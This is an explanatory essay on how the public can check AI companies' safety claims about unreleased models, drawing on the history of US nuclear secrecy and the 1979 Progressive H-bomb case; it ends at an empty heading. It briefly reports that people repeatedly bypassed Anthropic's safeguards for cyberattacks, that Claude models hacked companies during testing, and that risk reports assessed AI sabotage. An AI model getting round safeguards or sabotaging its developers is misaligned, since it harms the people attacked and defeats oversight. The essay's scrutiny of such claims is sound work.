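# How the public can check safety claims about AI models it is not allowed to see

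## Safety claims about unreleased models and what checking them takes

AI companies regularly make safety claims, which are public statements about how dangerous their systems are and how well they have guarded against the danger. A company may claim that a system lacks a dangerous ability, that its safeguards work, that its overall risk is low, or that it is too dangerous to release. When a system is on sale, outsiders can buy access and test the claim. But companies restrict many of the most capable systems, known as frontier models, to their own staff or a few organisations they choose. The public hears claims about these unreleased models but cannot use them. The United States has faced a similar difficulty since 1945 with nuclear weapons and reactors, where the law kept much of the evidence secret.

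### How far ahead the unreleased models are

In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic used a research version of the company's Claude model, which has not been released, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, citing sources, that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that many employees doubt the companies can release them safely.

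AI companies can use a model internally for months before releasing it. Anthropic's staff began using the first version of Claude Mythos on 24 February 2026. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from that summer, complains that the public still could not use it four months later. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders write that OpenAI finished GPT-4's main training run about seven months before release and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months.

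Test scores measure the gap between internal and public models better than dates do. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, got scores for Anthropic's internal models and charted them in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The scores use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many standard tests into one number. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* calculates from that chart that the best internal model was, on average, about 5 points ahead of the best public one between late February and late September 2026. Other ways of counting gave 4.5 and 5.4.

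Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found that in 2026 the best freely downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or about four months. At that rate, Anthropic's 5-point internal lead was worth about two and a half months, though the conversion is rough because the two versions of the index are not interchangeable. Buck and Anders separately guess that an employee's private information is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The match is probably partly luck, since one number comes from a single company's test scores and the other is a well-connected researcher's hunch about everything insiders know.

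Forecasts differ on whether the gap will grow. Buck and Anders expected competition to shrink it in the near term, but expected it to widen later if one company gets far ahead. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects it to widen for two reasons. Release requires work on filters, interfaces and legal review that a company racing to build the next model would rather skip, and as progress speeds up, the same number of months covers a bigger difference in ability. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, while only a fifth expected public release.

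When a model is released, its users also do some of the checking. They find faults and complain in public, and companies often fix the faults. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that internal use removes this pressure, even though internal models help shape what the company sells next.

### Four kinds of claim

Claims that a model lacks an ability are hard to establish, although they look the most testable. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and judged that it probably could not fully and reliably take over frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model did so well on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks that the results could not set an upper limit on its ability, and the judgment relied on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. Success on a task proves that a model has an ability, but testers may not find an ability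 that the model has, because they did not prompt it in the right way or ran out of hard enough tasks.

Claims that safeguards work can affect who is allowed to buy a model. In November 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it described as the same model underneath. Fable is on general sale because, according to Anthropic, it has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while organisations must apply for Mythos. That claim depends on how well the safeguards hold up against people who try to get round them, and Anthropic's record on this is mixed. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) cites a September 2026 Anthropic report on "bad actors" who had repeatedly bypassed the company's safeguards, in some cases for cyberattacks.

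A claim that the overall risk is low combines the other two and adds assumptions about how people will use the model. Such a claim can be right overall even when some of its parts are doubtful. In 2025 Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined that argument. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined a later risk report, a document in which a company argues how dangerous its models are. The later review agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

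A company may also claim that a model is too dangerous to release, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it opened Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. A company can benefit from such a claim even though it seems to speak against its own product. The claim can advertise how powerful the product is, and a withheld model is valuable to its owner. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote that the company's Astra model was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" while it was not generally available (quoted in Liberty, 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*). These benefits don't show that Anthropic was wrong about Mythos. *Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively argues that it was, and that the model should have been released soon after training because it posed no significant risk of global catastrophe. Readers without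 access to the model had little evidence for choosing between the two positions, as with reassuring claims.

### What a checker needs

Checking any of the four requires a claim precise enough to be proved false, the evidence for it, the method that produced the evidence, access to the right version of the model, and freedom to report the result. Secrecy limits some of these more than others.

Companies usually publish the claim itself, since they want people to hear it, but the public version may be less precise than the private one. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, which METR read, the company put its central estimate just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Both versions are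 defensible, but a reader of the public one would be more confident that Anthropic had not yet reached a factor of two.

Evidence is the hardest part of these safety claims for outsiders to check. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied substantially on internal test suites, internal monitoring and a staff survey that outsiders could not see, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes. Publishing longer reports does not solve this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded of the company's long reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

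A company can often describe its method without revealing much, and the description alone can be enough to show that a claim is poorly supported. METR (2026) concluded in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that the staff survey had problems with sample size and framing, and its questions were too coarse to provide much information about the level of risk.

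A single model name can cover several systems, so checking a safety claim requires access to the version the claim is about. Companies often run models internally with key safeguards switched off, so tests of the public product may reveal little about the version that staff use. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI made this point to reporters in September 2026. When Claude models hacked three companies during testing that year, they were running without the monitoring and filters that Anthropic puts on its public versions. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that researchers also deliberately train some internal models to be as dangerous as possible in order to study them.

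Outsiders tend to give up freedom to report in exchange for access and information. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a staff member and ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. This is far more than the public gets. METR worked unpaid and drafted the summary, which Anthropic could then review and edit before METR signed off on it. Readers therefore have to trust that METR refused any edit that mattered.

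### What an independent check is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives a rough estimate of how much a company's safety claim should change a reader's mind. As an invented example, suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is unsafe. Out of 100 such models, 20 would be unsafe and 80 safe. Suppose also that the company would call a model safe 95% of the time when it is safe and 80% of the time when it is not. It would then call 76 of the safe models and 16 of the unsafe ones safe. Of those 92 models, 16 are unsafe, so the company's claim lowers the reader's estimate only slightly, from 20% to about 17%.

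Suppose a reviewer with full access and no need to please the company looks at the same 100 models, and passes 90% of the safe ones (72 of 80) and 30% of the unsafe ones (6 of 20). A model that passes then has a 6 in 78 chance of being unsafe, or about 8%. The reviewer is slightly worse than the company at recognising safe models, so the improvement comes entirely from failing more of the unsafe ones.

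If the company chooses what the reviewer sees, some of that gain is lost. Suppose the reviewer never sees the worst evidence and now passes 60% of the unsafe models. Of the 84 models that pass, 12 are then unsafe, or 14%, which is much closer to the company's own figure.

The same arithmetic applies when the company says a model is dangerous. With the rates above, it would call 4 of the 80 safe models and 4 of the 20 unsafe ones dangerous, so a warning would raise the reader's estimate that the model is unsafe from 20% to 50%. If the company also wants to keep its best models to itself, and so calls 12 of the safe models dangerous, a warning raises the estimate only to 25%. In practice, the reader has to guess these rates from track records and motives, and secrecy hides much of the track record.

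### Why companies withhold models and evidence

Companies most readily cite misuse as their reason for holding back a model. The strongest version of the argument is that a company cannot count on a model to refuse a determined user who keeps rewording a request for help with a bioweapon, and one success could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Delay also gives defenders a head start. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) describes the months before release as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms could use the new model to find and patch holes before attackers get it. Even *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that holding back the first models that pose a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably lower the risk in the short term.

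But this argument is about outsiders using the model, and the company itself still uses it. As early as 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* warned against treating undeployed systems as completely safe, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Patel goes further, arguing that a model too poorly controlled for the public is certainly too poorly controlled to help build its successor. The misuse argument is also weaker as a reason to withhold evidence than as a reason to withhold the model. A transcript of a successful attack on a safeguard might teach someone to repeat it, but a score on a hacking test wouldn't teach anyone to hack.

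Companies also have a commercial reason to withhold a model, which is less noble but in some ways stronger. A company that spends heavily on a model has little reason to give rivals a tool that would speed up their research, or outputs they could use to train a cheap copy. Withholding information from rivals can also be defended on safety grounds. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the company's research speed, and said that it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If a race between companies is itself dangerous, keeping such details from competitors makes some sense. But evidence about how fast AI is improving AI is also what the public would most need to judge the risk, and the company deciding what to cut has money at stake.

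The third reason for secrecy is state security, mainly the risk of theft. A government that steals an internal model immediately catches up with the leading developers, whereas a released model gives it only what its rivals have had for months. Delaney and Acharya fear that a stolen system able to automate research could shift the balance of power between countries. The risk of theft is a strong reason to guard a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training methods, but a much weaker reason to hide a risk estimate, which is of little use to a thief unless it describes the company's security measures.

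### Why compare AI with nuclear history

In October 2026, a former safety lead at OpenAI called for AI to be regulated like nuclear power plants (Chen 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). That comparison is about engineering and rules. Nuclear history is also useful for studying secrecy, because it is long and some of its records are now public. Officials made safety claims for decades under the Atomic Energy Act, outsiders tried many ways of checking them, and historians can now compare some of those claims with what the officials knew.

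AI secrets differ from nuclear secrets in two ways that affect what carries over. Most AI secrets belong to companies, which can publish them at any time and often have no duty to explain why they don't. AI secrets also become outdated quickly. Besides the four-month average lag, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts freely downloadable models six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. An AI inquiry that takes a year will probably describe a model its maker has already replaced, whereas a nuclear inquiry could take years and still concern a weapon in service.

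Anyone can also pay to test a slightly weaker Claude, which was never possible with warheads. Outsiders can learn a good deal this way, but they can also misread the trend. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on the public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. When the internal models were included, the estimated pace was about 1.9 times the old one.

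## How nuclear and AI information becomes secret

In the United States, nuclear information is secret by law, whoever produces it. Most secret information about AI is secret only because a company has decided not to publish it. Someone checking a safety claim is therefore usually free to publish a company secret they work out independently, but publishing a nuclear secret worked out the same way may be a crime.

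### Restricted Data

Congress set up the nuclear secrecy system in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which also moved control of atomic energy from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes an early draft that would have left basic science open and controlled only the related technical information. Legislators struggled to separate the two, and news of Soviet spying in early 1946 strengthened the case for tight control. The final act put nearly everything into one category, called Restricted Data. It covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the uranium or plutonium that fuels a bomb or reactor, and generating power from that fuel. Only people with a security clearance could see it.

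The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 replaced the 1946 act, partly so that private industry could build nuclear power stations. Congress added weapon design to the definition of Restricted Data and made it easier to release information, but kept the central rule that information fitting the definition is restricted from the moment it exists. No official has to mark it or even know about it, so people call it "born secret".

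Under rules that presidents set by executive order, ordinary government information is open until an authorised official decides that it meets the criteria for secrecy. The official can classify only information that the government owns or controls. But Restricted Data can come from anyone, including a private citizen working at home. Strictly speaking, officials cannot make information Restricted Data, because that depends only on whether it fits the definition. They can only release it. Quist notes that people without clearance could therefore write down Restricted Data and then not be allowed to keep their own notes.

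The penalties depend on the person's state of mind. Someone who passes on Restricted Data intending to injure the United States can go to prison for life. Someone who only has reason to believe that others will use it to injure the country faces up to ten years. The Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction against anyone who is "about to" break the law. For a writer or researcher, the injunction is probably the bigger threat, because the government can get one before publication and without first winning a criminal trial. The government has sought such an injunction against a private publisher only once, in 1979, when it stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb.

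Prosecutions for leaking Restricted Data are rare. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, attribute this to the difficulty of holding a public trial without revealing more secrets, and note that prosecutors often charge nuclear leaks under the Espionage Act instead. Most people who write about nuclear weapons will therefore never be taken to court, but they can't be sure which information is restricted, since the guides that tell officials what to withhold are themselves partly secret.

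### A bomb design from public sources

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a physics undergraduate at Princeton, used public information to design an atomic bomb on paper. He wanted to test whether the government was guarding plutonium well enough, and reasoned that it was not if a student with below-average marks could design a workable bomb. According to Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?*, the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

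Phillips could therefore tell people that he had designed a bomb, but could not show them the design. His argument depended on the design being workable, and physicists without clearance could not check it for mistakes. An engineer who calculated from textbooks that a particular warhead might explode in a fire would face the same problem. The calculation would concern the design of an atomic weapon, so it could be Restricted Data even if every number in it came from a library. A more accurate calculation would also give the government a stronger case for suppressing it.

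Since 1998, a rule has given private researchers some protection by requiring the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary to decide personally, and in writing, before the department treats privately produced information as Restricted Data. The Secretary first made such a decision in June 2001, for work on separating isotopes with lasers. The rule makes it less likely that a junior official will silence a researcher without much thought, but researchers still can't tell from it in advance which results they may publish.

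### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s the US government tested how much protection this secrecy gave. The Livermore weapons laboratory in California wanted to know whether another country, the "Nth" to get the bomb, could design one without access to secrets. In May 1964 it asked two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons to design an explosive powerful enough to matter militarily, using anything in the open literature. One left and the laboratory replaced him, so three people took part: David Dobson, David Pipkorn and Robert Selden.

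The physicists could choose between two designs. A gun-type bomb fires one piece of uranium into another and is fairly simple. An implosion bomb squeezes a ball of plutonium with precisely timed explosives, and they chose this partly because it was the harder problem. They could not detonate anything, so they described each experiment in writing, and weapons scientists at the laboratory worked out what would have happened and told them. They had a design by the end of 1966. The laboratory's summary report put the work at about three person-years over two and a half years. The physicists later learned that their bomb would probably have worked, with a yield similar to that of the one dropped on Hiroshima.

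The experiment is good evidence that secrecy about basic bomb design does not stop a few competent physicists from working it out. It is weaker evidence about what a real country could do. Some of the best scientists in the world answered the written questions, whereas a new weapons programme would have had to pay for experiments to get those answers, and would sometimes have got the experiments wrong. Dobson and Selden also did not have to make plutonium, which is by far the hardest part of building a bomb. And they attempted a first-generation weapon, so we can learn little from their success about whether secrecy protects the small, efficient warheads that came later.

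Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, draws a similar conclusion from what countries have done. He told D'Agostino (2021) that access to written information rarely explains why a state succeeded or failed in getting the bomb, and that cost, politics, allies and sabotage explain more. He does not think the case for secrecy is crazy, since any delay gives diplomats more time, but he says evidence for it is hard to find.

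In at least one case, secrecy may have mattered a great deal. In 1940, physicists in the United States held back a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Quist thinks their programme might have gone quite differently if they had seen the American result. The result was worth keeping secret because it came early and would have corrected the Germans' mistake.

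Wellerstein also notes that most technologies require skill and equipment to turn written information into something that works, but that computer viruses are an exception because the code itself is the virus. The weights of a trained model are similar, since anyone who steals them and has enough computing power can run the model. The poor record of nuclear secrecy is therefore a weak argument for guarding weights less closely, though it does count against hiding risk estimates and test scores.

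### How AI information becomes secret

Most secret information about AI models is protected as a trade secret. US law protects business information that is valuable because others don't know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. No official reviews the company's decision to keep information secret, and the company does not have to argue that publication would endanger anyone. People outside the company, such as customers and evaluators, sign confidentiality agreements in return for access.

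Unlike the born-secret rule, trade secrecy does not forbid independent discovery. A researcher who works out from public evidence how a company trained a model has not stolen anything and can usually publish, although the terms of service may restrict what paying users can do with the product. But if the company refuses to confirm the result, readers may have no way to tell whether it is correct.

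Companies and scientists also voluntarily withhold results they think would be dangerous to publish. Nuclear physicists did this before the government asked them to. In February 1939, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist at Columbia University, began pressing colleagues to hold back their work on fission. His first attempt failed, partly because the leading French group did not agree. In June 1940, the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to review papers before publication. The committee sent sensitive papers to a limited number of researchers, and journals were to publish them later with their original dates so that authors kept the credit. AI companies have no equivalent committee, so each decides for itself what is too dangerous to publish.

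Ordinary classification applies to AI when the government is involved, for example when an agency tests a model against secret information or pays for military work. The government can also order an inventor to keep a patent application secret. But outside the nuclear field, a company's private discovery does not become classified just because it is dangerous, so officials often have to ask the company to keep quiet or stop the research.

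### The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI discovered flaws in the mathematics behind some internet encryption while each company was testing models it had not released. Both companies told the government. On 2 December the NSA, the US agency for code-breaking and eavesdropping, and two other federal offices announced that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but did not name the cryptography. They said the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to it. The next day *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their cryptography research at the NSA's request.

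Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They did not mention a pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same things. A reader with only this document would probably conclude that the research was continuing.

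Unnamed sources gave a different account in a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, saying that Google had also paused and that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, agrees that the government asked but says it is unclear whether every company complied. The sources also told Reuters that the NSA was considering further rules that would require people in the industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and give the agency a first look at any significant finding. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

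The US government has long kept some nuclear information secret by asking people to withhold it or to stop their research. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article about the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine agreed and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the later 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop private research on enriching uranium with centrifuges, and all four stopped. The magazine and the companies could have refused and made the government defend its reasons in court. Because they complied, there was no order for outsiders to read or challenge.

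In the cryptography case, the public has to trust the government and the companies when they say there is no immediate threat. They may well be right, but they have not said which systems are affected. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) says that the outside experts who know the details are apparently sworn to secrecy and could lose access if they speak. Others have had to guess. The chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the two most common kinds of web encryption were affected, while a former NSA official said that people were reading too much into the warnings.

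Still, this is one of the better cases for secrecy. A description of the attack might be nearly as useful to a criminal as the attack itself, as with Wellerstein's virus. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. The reason for keeping the pause itself secret is less clear. VandeHei approves of the government's handling of the cryptography findings, but he also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He likens this to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, a company might hold back a model because officials objected, and the public would not know about the objection or the reasons for it.

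### Nuclear knowledge inside AI models

The born-secret rule may already apply to one kind of AI information. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model which gives a user instructions for building a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled them entirely from public sources. In their view, if a company keeps the weights private and filters the answers, perhaps only the dangerous answers are born secret. If it publishes the weights, users can strip out the safeguards, and the model itself, or the part of it that holds the nuclear knowledge, may have been secret since training.

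The law also requires intent to injure the United States, or at least reason to believe that someone will use the information to do so. Zhang and Henderson suggest that AI companies may have met the second condition by warning publicly that their models could soon help people build such weapons. If courts accepted this argument, a company that published an honest warning would be in a worse legal position than one that kept quiet.

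Zhang and Henderson think there is a "high chance" that a court would find a violation, which seems too confident. They rely heavily on the 1979 injunction, which came from a single district court and does not bind other courts, and they do not address the 1998 rule that the Secretary of Energy must decide such cases in writing. Still, a company would not want to be the test case. It also can't easily find out whether its model can reveal a nuclear secret, because only people who already know the secret can recognise it, and a correct answer would itself be Restricted Data.

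Anthropic has dealt with this by letting the government do the testing. Since 2024 it has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after US warheads. In its May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said that it ran no nuclear tests of its own, that the NNSA shared only high-level measurements and guidance with it, and that it would not publish the NNSA's results. The public therefore gets less evidence on nuclear weapons than on hacking or biology.

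The two organisations also built a filter to detect dangerous nuclear conversations, which Anthropic described in August 2025. The NNSA could not share its secret test questions, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so the agency wrote a list of warning signs that it could share. Anthropic used the list to generate several hundred artificial prompts, some dangerous and some harmless. The filter caught about 95% of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

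These are good results on an easy kind of test. The same company wrote the prompts and built the filter, and real attackers might use phrasing it did not anticipate. The sample is also too small to rule out a low rate of false alarms. If 150 of the prompts were harmless, a filter that wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of them. Outsiders cannot run a better test, because they have not seen the warning signs or the NNSA's questions.

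*Wired* quoted critics of the project in October 2025. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued that if Anthropic had not trained its model on sensitive nuclear material, the NNSA's failure to extract any would not show that its questions were thorough, because the model might simply lack the information. This is a serious objection to the claim that the safeguards work, but it is less damaging to the claim that the model is safe, since a model without the information needed to build a bomb is also safe in that respect. However, Phillips and the Livermore physicists started without secret material too, so a capable enough model might be able to work out information missing from its training data. Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists took the risk more seriously but wanted Anthropic to explain its concerns in more detail, which it could presumably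 do without revealing any secrets.

### Proposals to classify AI research

Some people want a law for AI research like the Atomic Energy Act, which covers nuclear research. It would let an agency classify dangerous findings, even those made by private companies or universities, and would penalize researchers who published them anyway. Mark and Scher, who study how such a law would hold up in court, consider the Atomic Energy Act a reasonable precedent but expect serious problems with the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

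Mark and Scher start from the fact that courts strongly protect academic work, and would probably protect commercial research too, though perhaps less. If the government enforced a ban on publishing that research, it would be imposing a prior restraint, which stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under the test that Mark and Scher take from that case, the government can block publication only if publication is sure to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

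This would be hard to show for most AI research. Everyone had seen what a nuclear bomb could do, whereas Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. The 2026 cryptography findings are a stronger case, since a working attack on common encryption could do direct, irreversible damage. But a judge would also read the government's statement that the threat was not immediate. Officials may find it easier to ask companies for a pause than to defend an order in court.

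A classification law for AI would also have to define what it covers. Congress found this difficult in 1946 even for nuclear physics, and AI research is broader. A method for making training more efficient can be used in a medical model or a weapon, and a study of how safeguards fail can help people repair them or break them. A definition as wide as the one for Restricted Data could make an outsider's evidence against a safety claim secret as soon as the outsider produced it.

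Mark and Scher think that a licensing system for releasing models would survive more easily in court. They expect courts to allow it if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to go to court, and if the government has to justify each refusal. They also argue that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect model weights, because weights are instructions to a machine and not a way for people to exchange ideas. Congress would still have to pass a new law, and the licensing agency might be too slow to keep up with the technology. But a law that covered only the release of models would leave researchers free to publish criticism of those models.

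In support of classification, Mark and Scher point out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, only nine countries have them, and there are no widely known cases of terrorists getting one. They suggest that secrecy may have helped indirectly. The difficulty of getting plutonium or enriched uranium probably helped more, given what Livermore found. Wellerstein thinks secrecy also did harm, because people came to assume that nuclear policy was too secret for outsiders to discuss, even when much of the information was public. He thinks this helped the US stockpile grow as large as it did, since most people didn't know how many weapons there were.

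## The Progressive case: a claim of danger tested in court

In March 1979 Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee, had to decide whether a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb was too dangerous to print. The government gave him secret evidence that the article's author and editors could not see, and he stopped publication. Six months later the government dropped the case, after a newspaper printed much the same information from another source.

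### From encyclopedias to a restraining order

*The Progressive* was a left-leaning political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editors asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had taken only a few science courses at university, to write about nuclear secrecy. He spent six months reading, interviewing officials and touring weapons plants with the Energy Department's permission. Morland (1999) recalls in *The Holocaust Bomb* that encyclopedias gave conflicting explanations of the hydrogen bomb, but two had drawings that turned out to be roughly correct. He worked out much of the rest by asking people in the field whether his diagrams were accurate.

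Morland wanted to show that the design of the hydrogen bomb was easy to find. He reasoned that if an amateur could find it, so could any government that wanted the bomb, and that secrecy mainly kept Americans out of decisions about their own weapons.

In February 1979 the managing editor, Samuel Day, sent a draft to four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory for technical review. The physicists later wrote a history of the case, *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), which describes how another copy reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT. Rathjens urged the magazine not to print the article. When the editors refused, he gave his copy to the Energy Department.

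*United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979) records that the magazine itself delivered the article to the department on 27 February and asked officials to check its technical accuracy. They could hardly answer, because correcting a mistake or confirming a detail would have revealed part of the secret. On 2 March they told the editors that parts of the article contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the editor, Erwin Knoll, replied that he was "incredulous" that someone with Morland's background could so easily have found what officials were calling perhaps the country's most important secret.

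The magazine refused to change the article. The government sued on 8 March, and the next day Warren issued a temporary restraining order without having read the manuscript. He said in court that he would want to think for "a long hard time" before giving a hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, then the dictator of Uganda. Uganda was far from able to build one. By the end of the month, Warren accepted that a country would need large, sophisticated industry and a group of imaginative scientists to do so.

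The government's lawyers conceded in a secret memorandum that suing the magazine had confirmed its article was essentially correct.

### What the experts told the judge

The government wanted to delete about a fifth of the article, which it said revealed three secret design ideas. Goodale (1979) pointed out in *'Born Classified'* that, under the born-secret rule, the government did not have to prove that anyone had classified or leaked the information. Warren mainly had to decide whether the ideas were already public and how much they would help a country that wanted a hydrogen bomb.

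Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had been responsible for the theoretical work on the first atomic bomb, gave the affidavit that impressed Warren most. He swore that the article, despite some technical errors, correctly described the essential design of the hydrogen bomb, and that the public literature did not. Bethe had written one of the two encyclopedia articles with a good drawing, though he apparently did not supply the drawing. For the defence, Theodore Postol, one of the Argonne physicists, swore that any competent physicist could reach Morland's conclusions from the other encyclopedia's diagram in hours rather than years.

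Neither Bethe nor Postol was ideally placed to judge how hard the secret was to find. Bethe already knew how the bomb worked, so he could tell whether Morland was right, but he had to imagine what someone without access to secret information could deduce. Postol had never worked on weapons, but he had read Morland's draft before writing his affidavit, so he too knew what to look for. He and his Argonne colleagues admitted that the draft contained ideas they had not thought of, although none of them had ever tried to design a hydrogen bomb.

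An experiment like the one Livermore ran in the 1960s might have settled this better than more affidavits. Someone could have given the encyclopedias to a few physicists who had not read Morland's article but had security clearances in case they succeeded. The test would have taken an afternoon if Postol was right.

The government also filed affidavits from the secretaries of state, defence and energy, but these added less than they seemed to. In the excerpts that the magazine printed as *The United States vs. The Progressive*, one official admits that he lacks the technical competence to assess the article and is relying on the other affidavits. His affidavit therefore repeated the weapons scientists' judgment and was not separate evidence of the danger.

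Those scientists did not all agree. Ray Kidder, a senior weapons physicist at Livermore, testified for the defence that the government's main technical affidavit was misleading and partly wrong. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked Warren to appoint an independent panel of experts to advise him, and the government objected that the dispute was more about judgment than facts. Warren declined, saying that a panel would "merely proliferate the opinions of experts arrayed on both sides". A panel could have told him which of the three ideas were already in print and whether Kidder's criticisms were sound, and he badly needed help with both, though he was probably right that the experts would have kept disagreeing about policy.

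He offered mediation instead, at the suggestion of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Each side would propose names, from which he would choose two senior weapons scientists and two people from the media, with a lawyer or retired judge as chair. All five would need clearances and would have ten days to help the parties agree on what to cut. They could have advised him well on whether the danger was real, but he did not plan to ask them. He gave the two sides until two o'clock that afternoon, 26 March, to respond and said he would issue an injunction if either refused. *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, a newspaper report from that week, says he ruled only after this last plea for voluntary cuts had failed.

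### Who could see the evidence

Anyone who wanted to read the secret filings or attend the closed hearings needed a security clearance. By Morland's count, the government issued 45 clearances to defence lawyers, typists, staff and expert witnesses, and another 23 to court personnel, including four judges. Seven more defence experts already had clearance. Morland, Knoll and Day refused it because they thought it would amount to a permanent gag order. Their fear was reasonable, because once they had seen the official version of the secret, they would have had trouble showing that anything they wrote later came from public sources.

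Five physicists who signed affidavits for the defence also could not legally read the article. Robert Richtmyer and Charles Schwartz refused clearance on principle, and the Justice Department would not clear Edward Cooperman, Roger Dittmann and Pierre Noyes before the March hearing. The five could say that the basic ideas were widely known, but not whether Morland's article went further.

The defence lawyers accepted security clearance, and then could not tell their clients what they had learned. Earl Munson, who argued the first hearings, at first had to guess which three ideas the government meant, and guessed partly wrong. The department's head of classification gave the correct list in a secret affidavit the next day. Much of the later argument was about a mistake in Morland's account of the third idea. Morland learned of the mistake only after the case ended, when he read his own lawyers'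 argument that the article could not reveal the third idea because he had got it wrong.

Two government weapons experts also told the court in secret that someone with access to classified designs must have helped Morland. Morland heard about the accusation and denied it, but could not read their reasons. DeVolpi and colleagues believe the accusation strongly affected Warren. They later examined the experts' analysis and found no justification for the charge.

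A criminal defendant can demand secret evidence for the defence, and the government sometimes drops a case to avoid revealing it. Morland notes that he and the editors did not have this right because they were defendants in a civil suit. Knoll later regretted cooperating with the secret proceedings and wished he had published at once in defiance of the court, though that might have led to an espionage trial.

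### The "disparity of risk"

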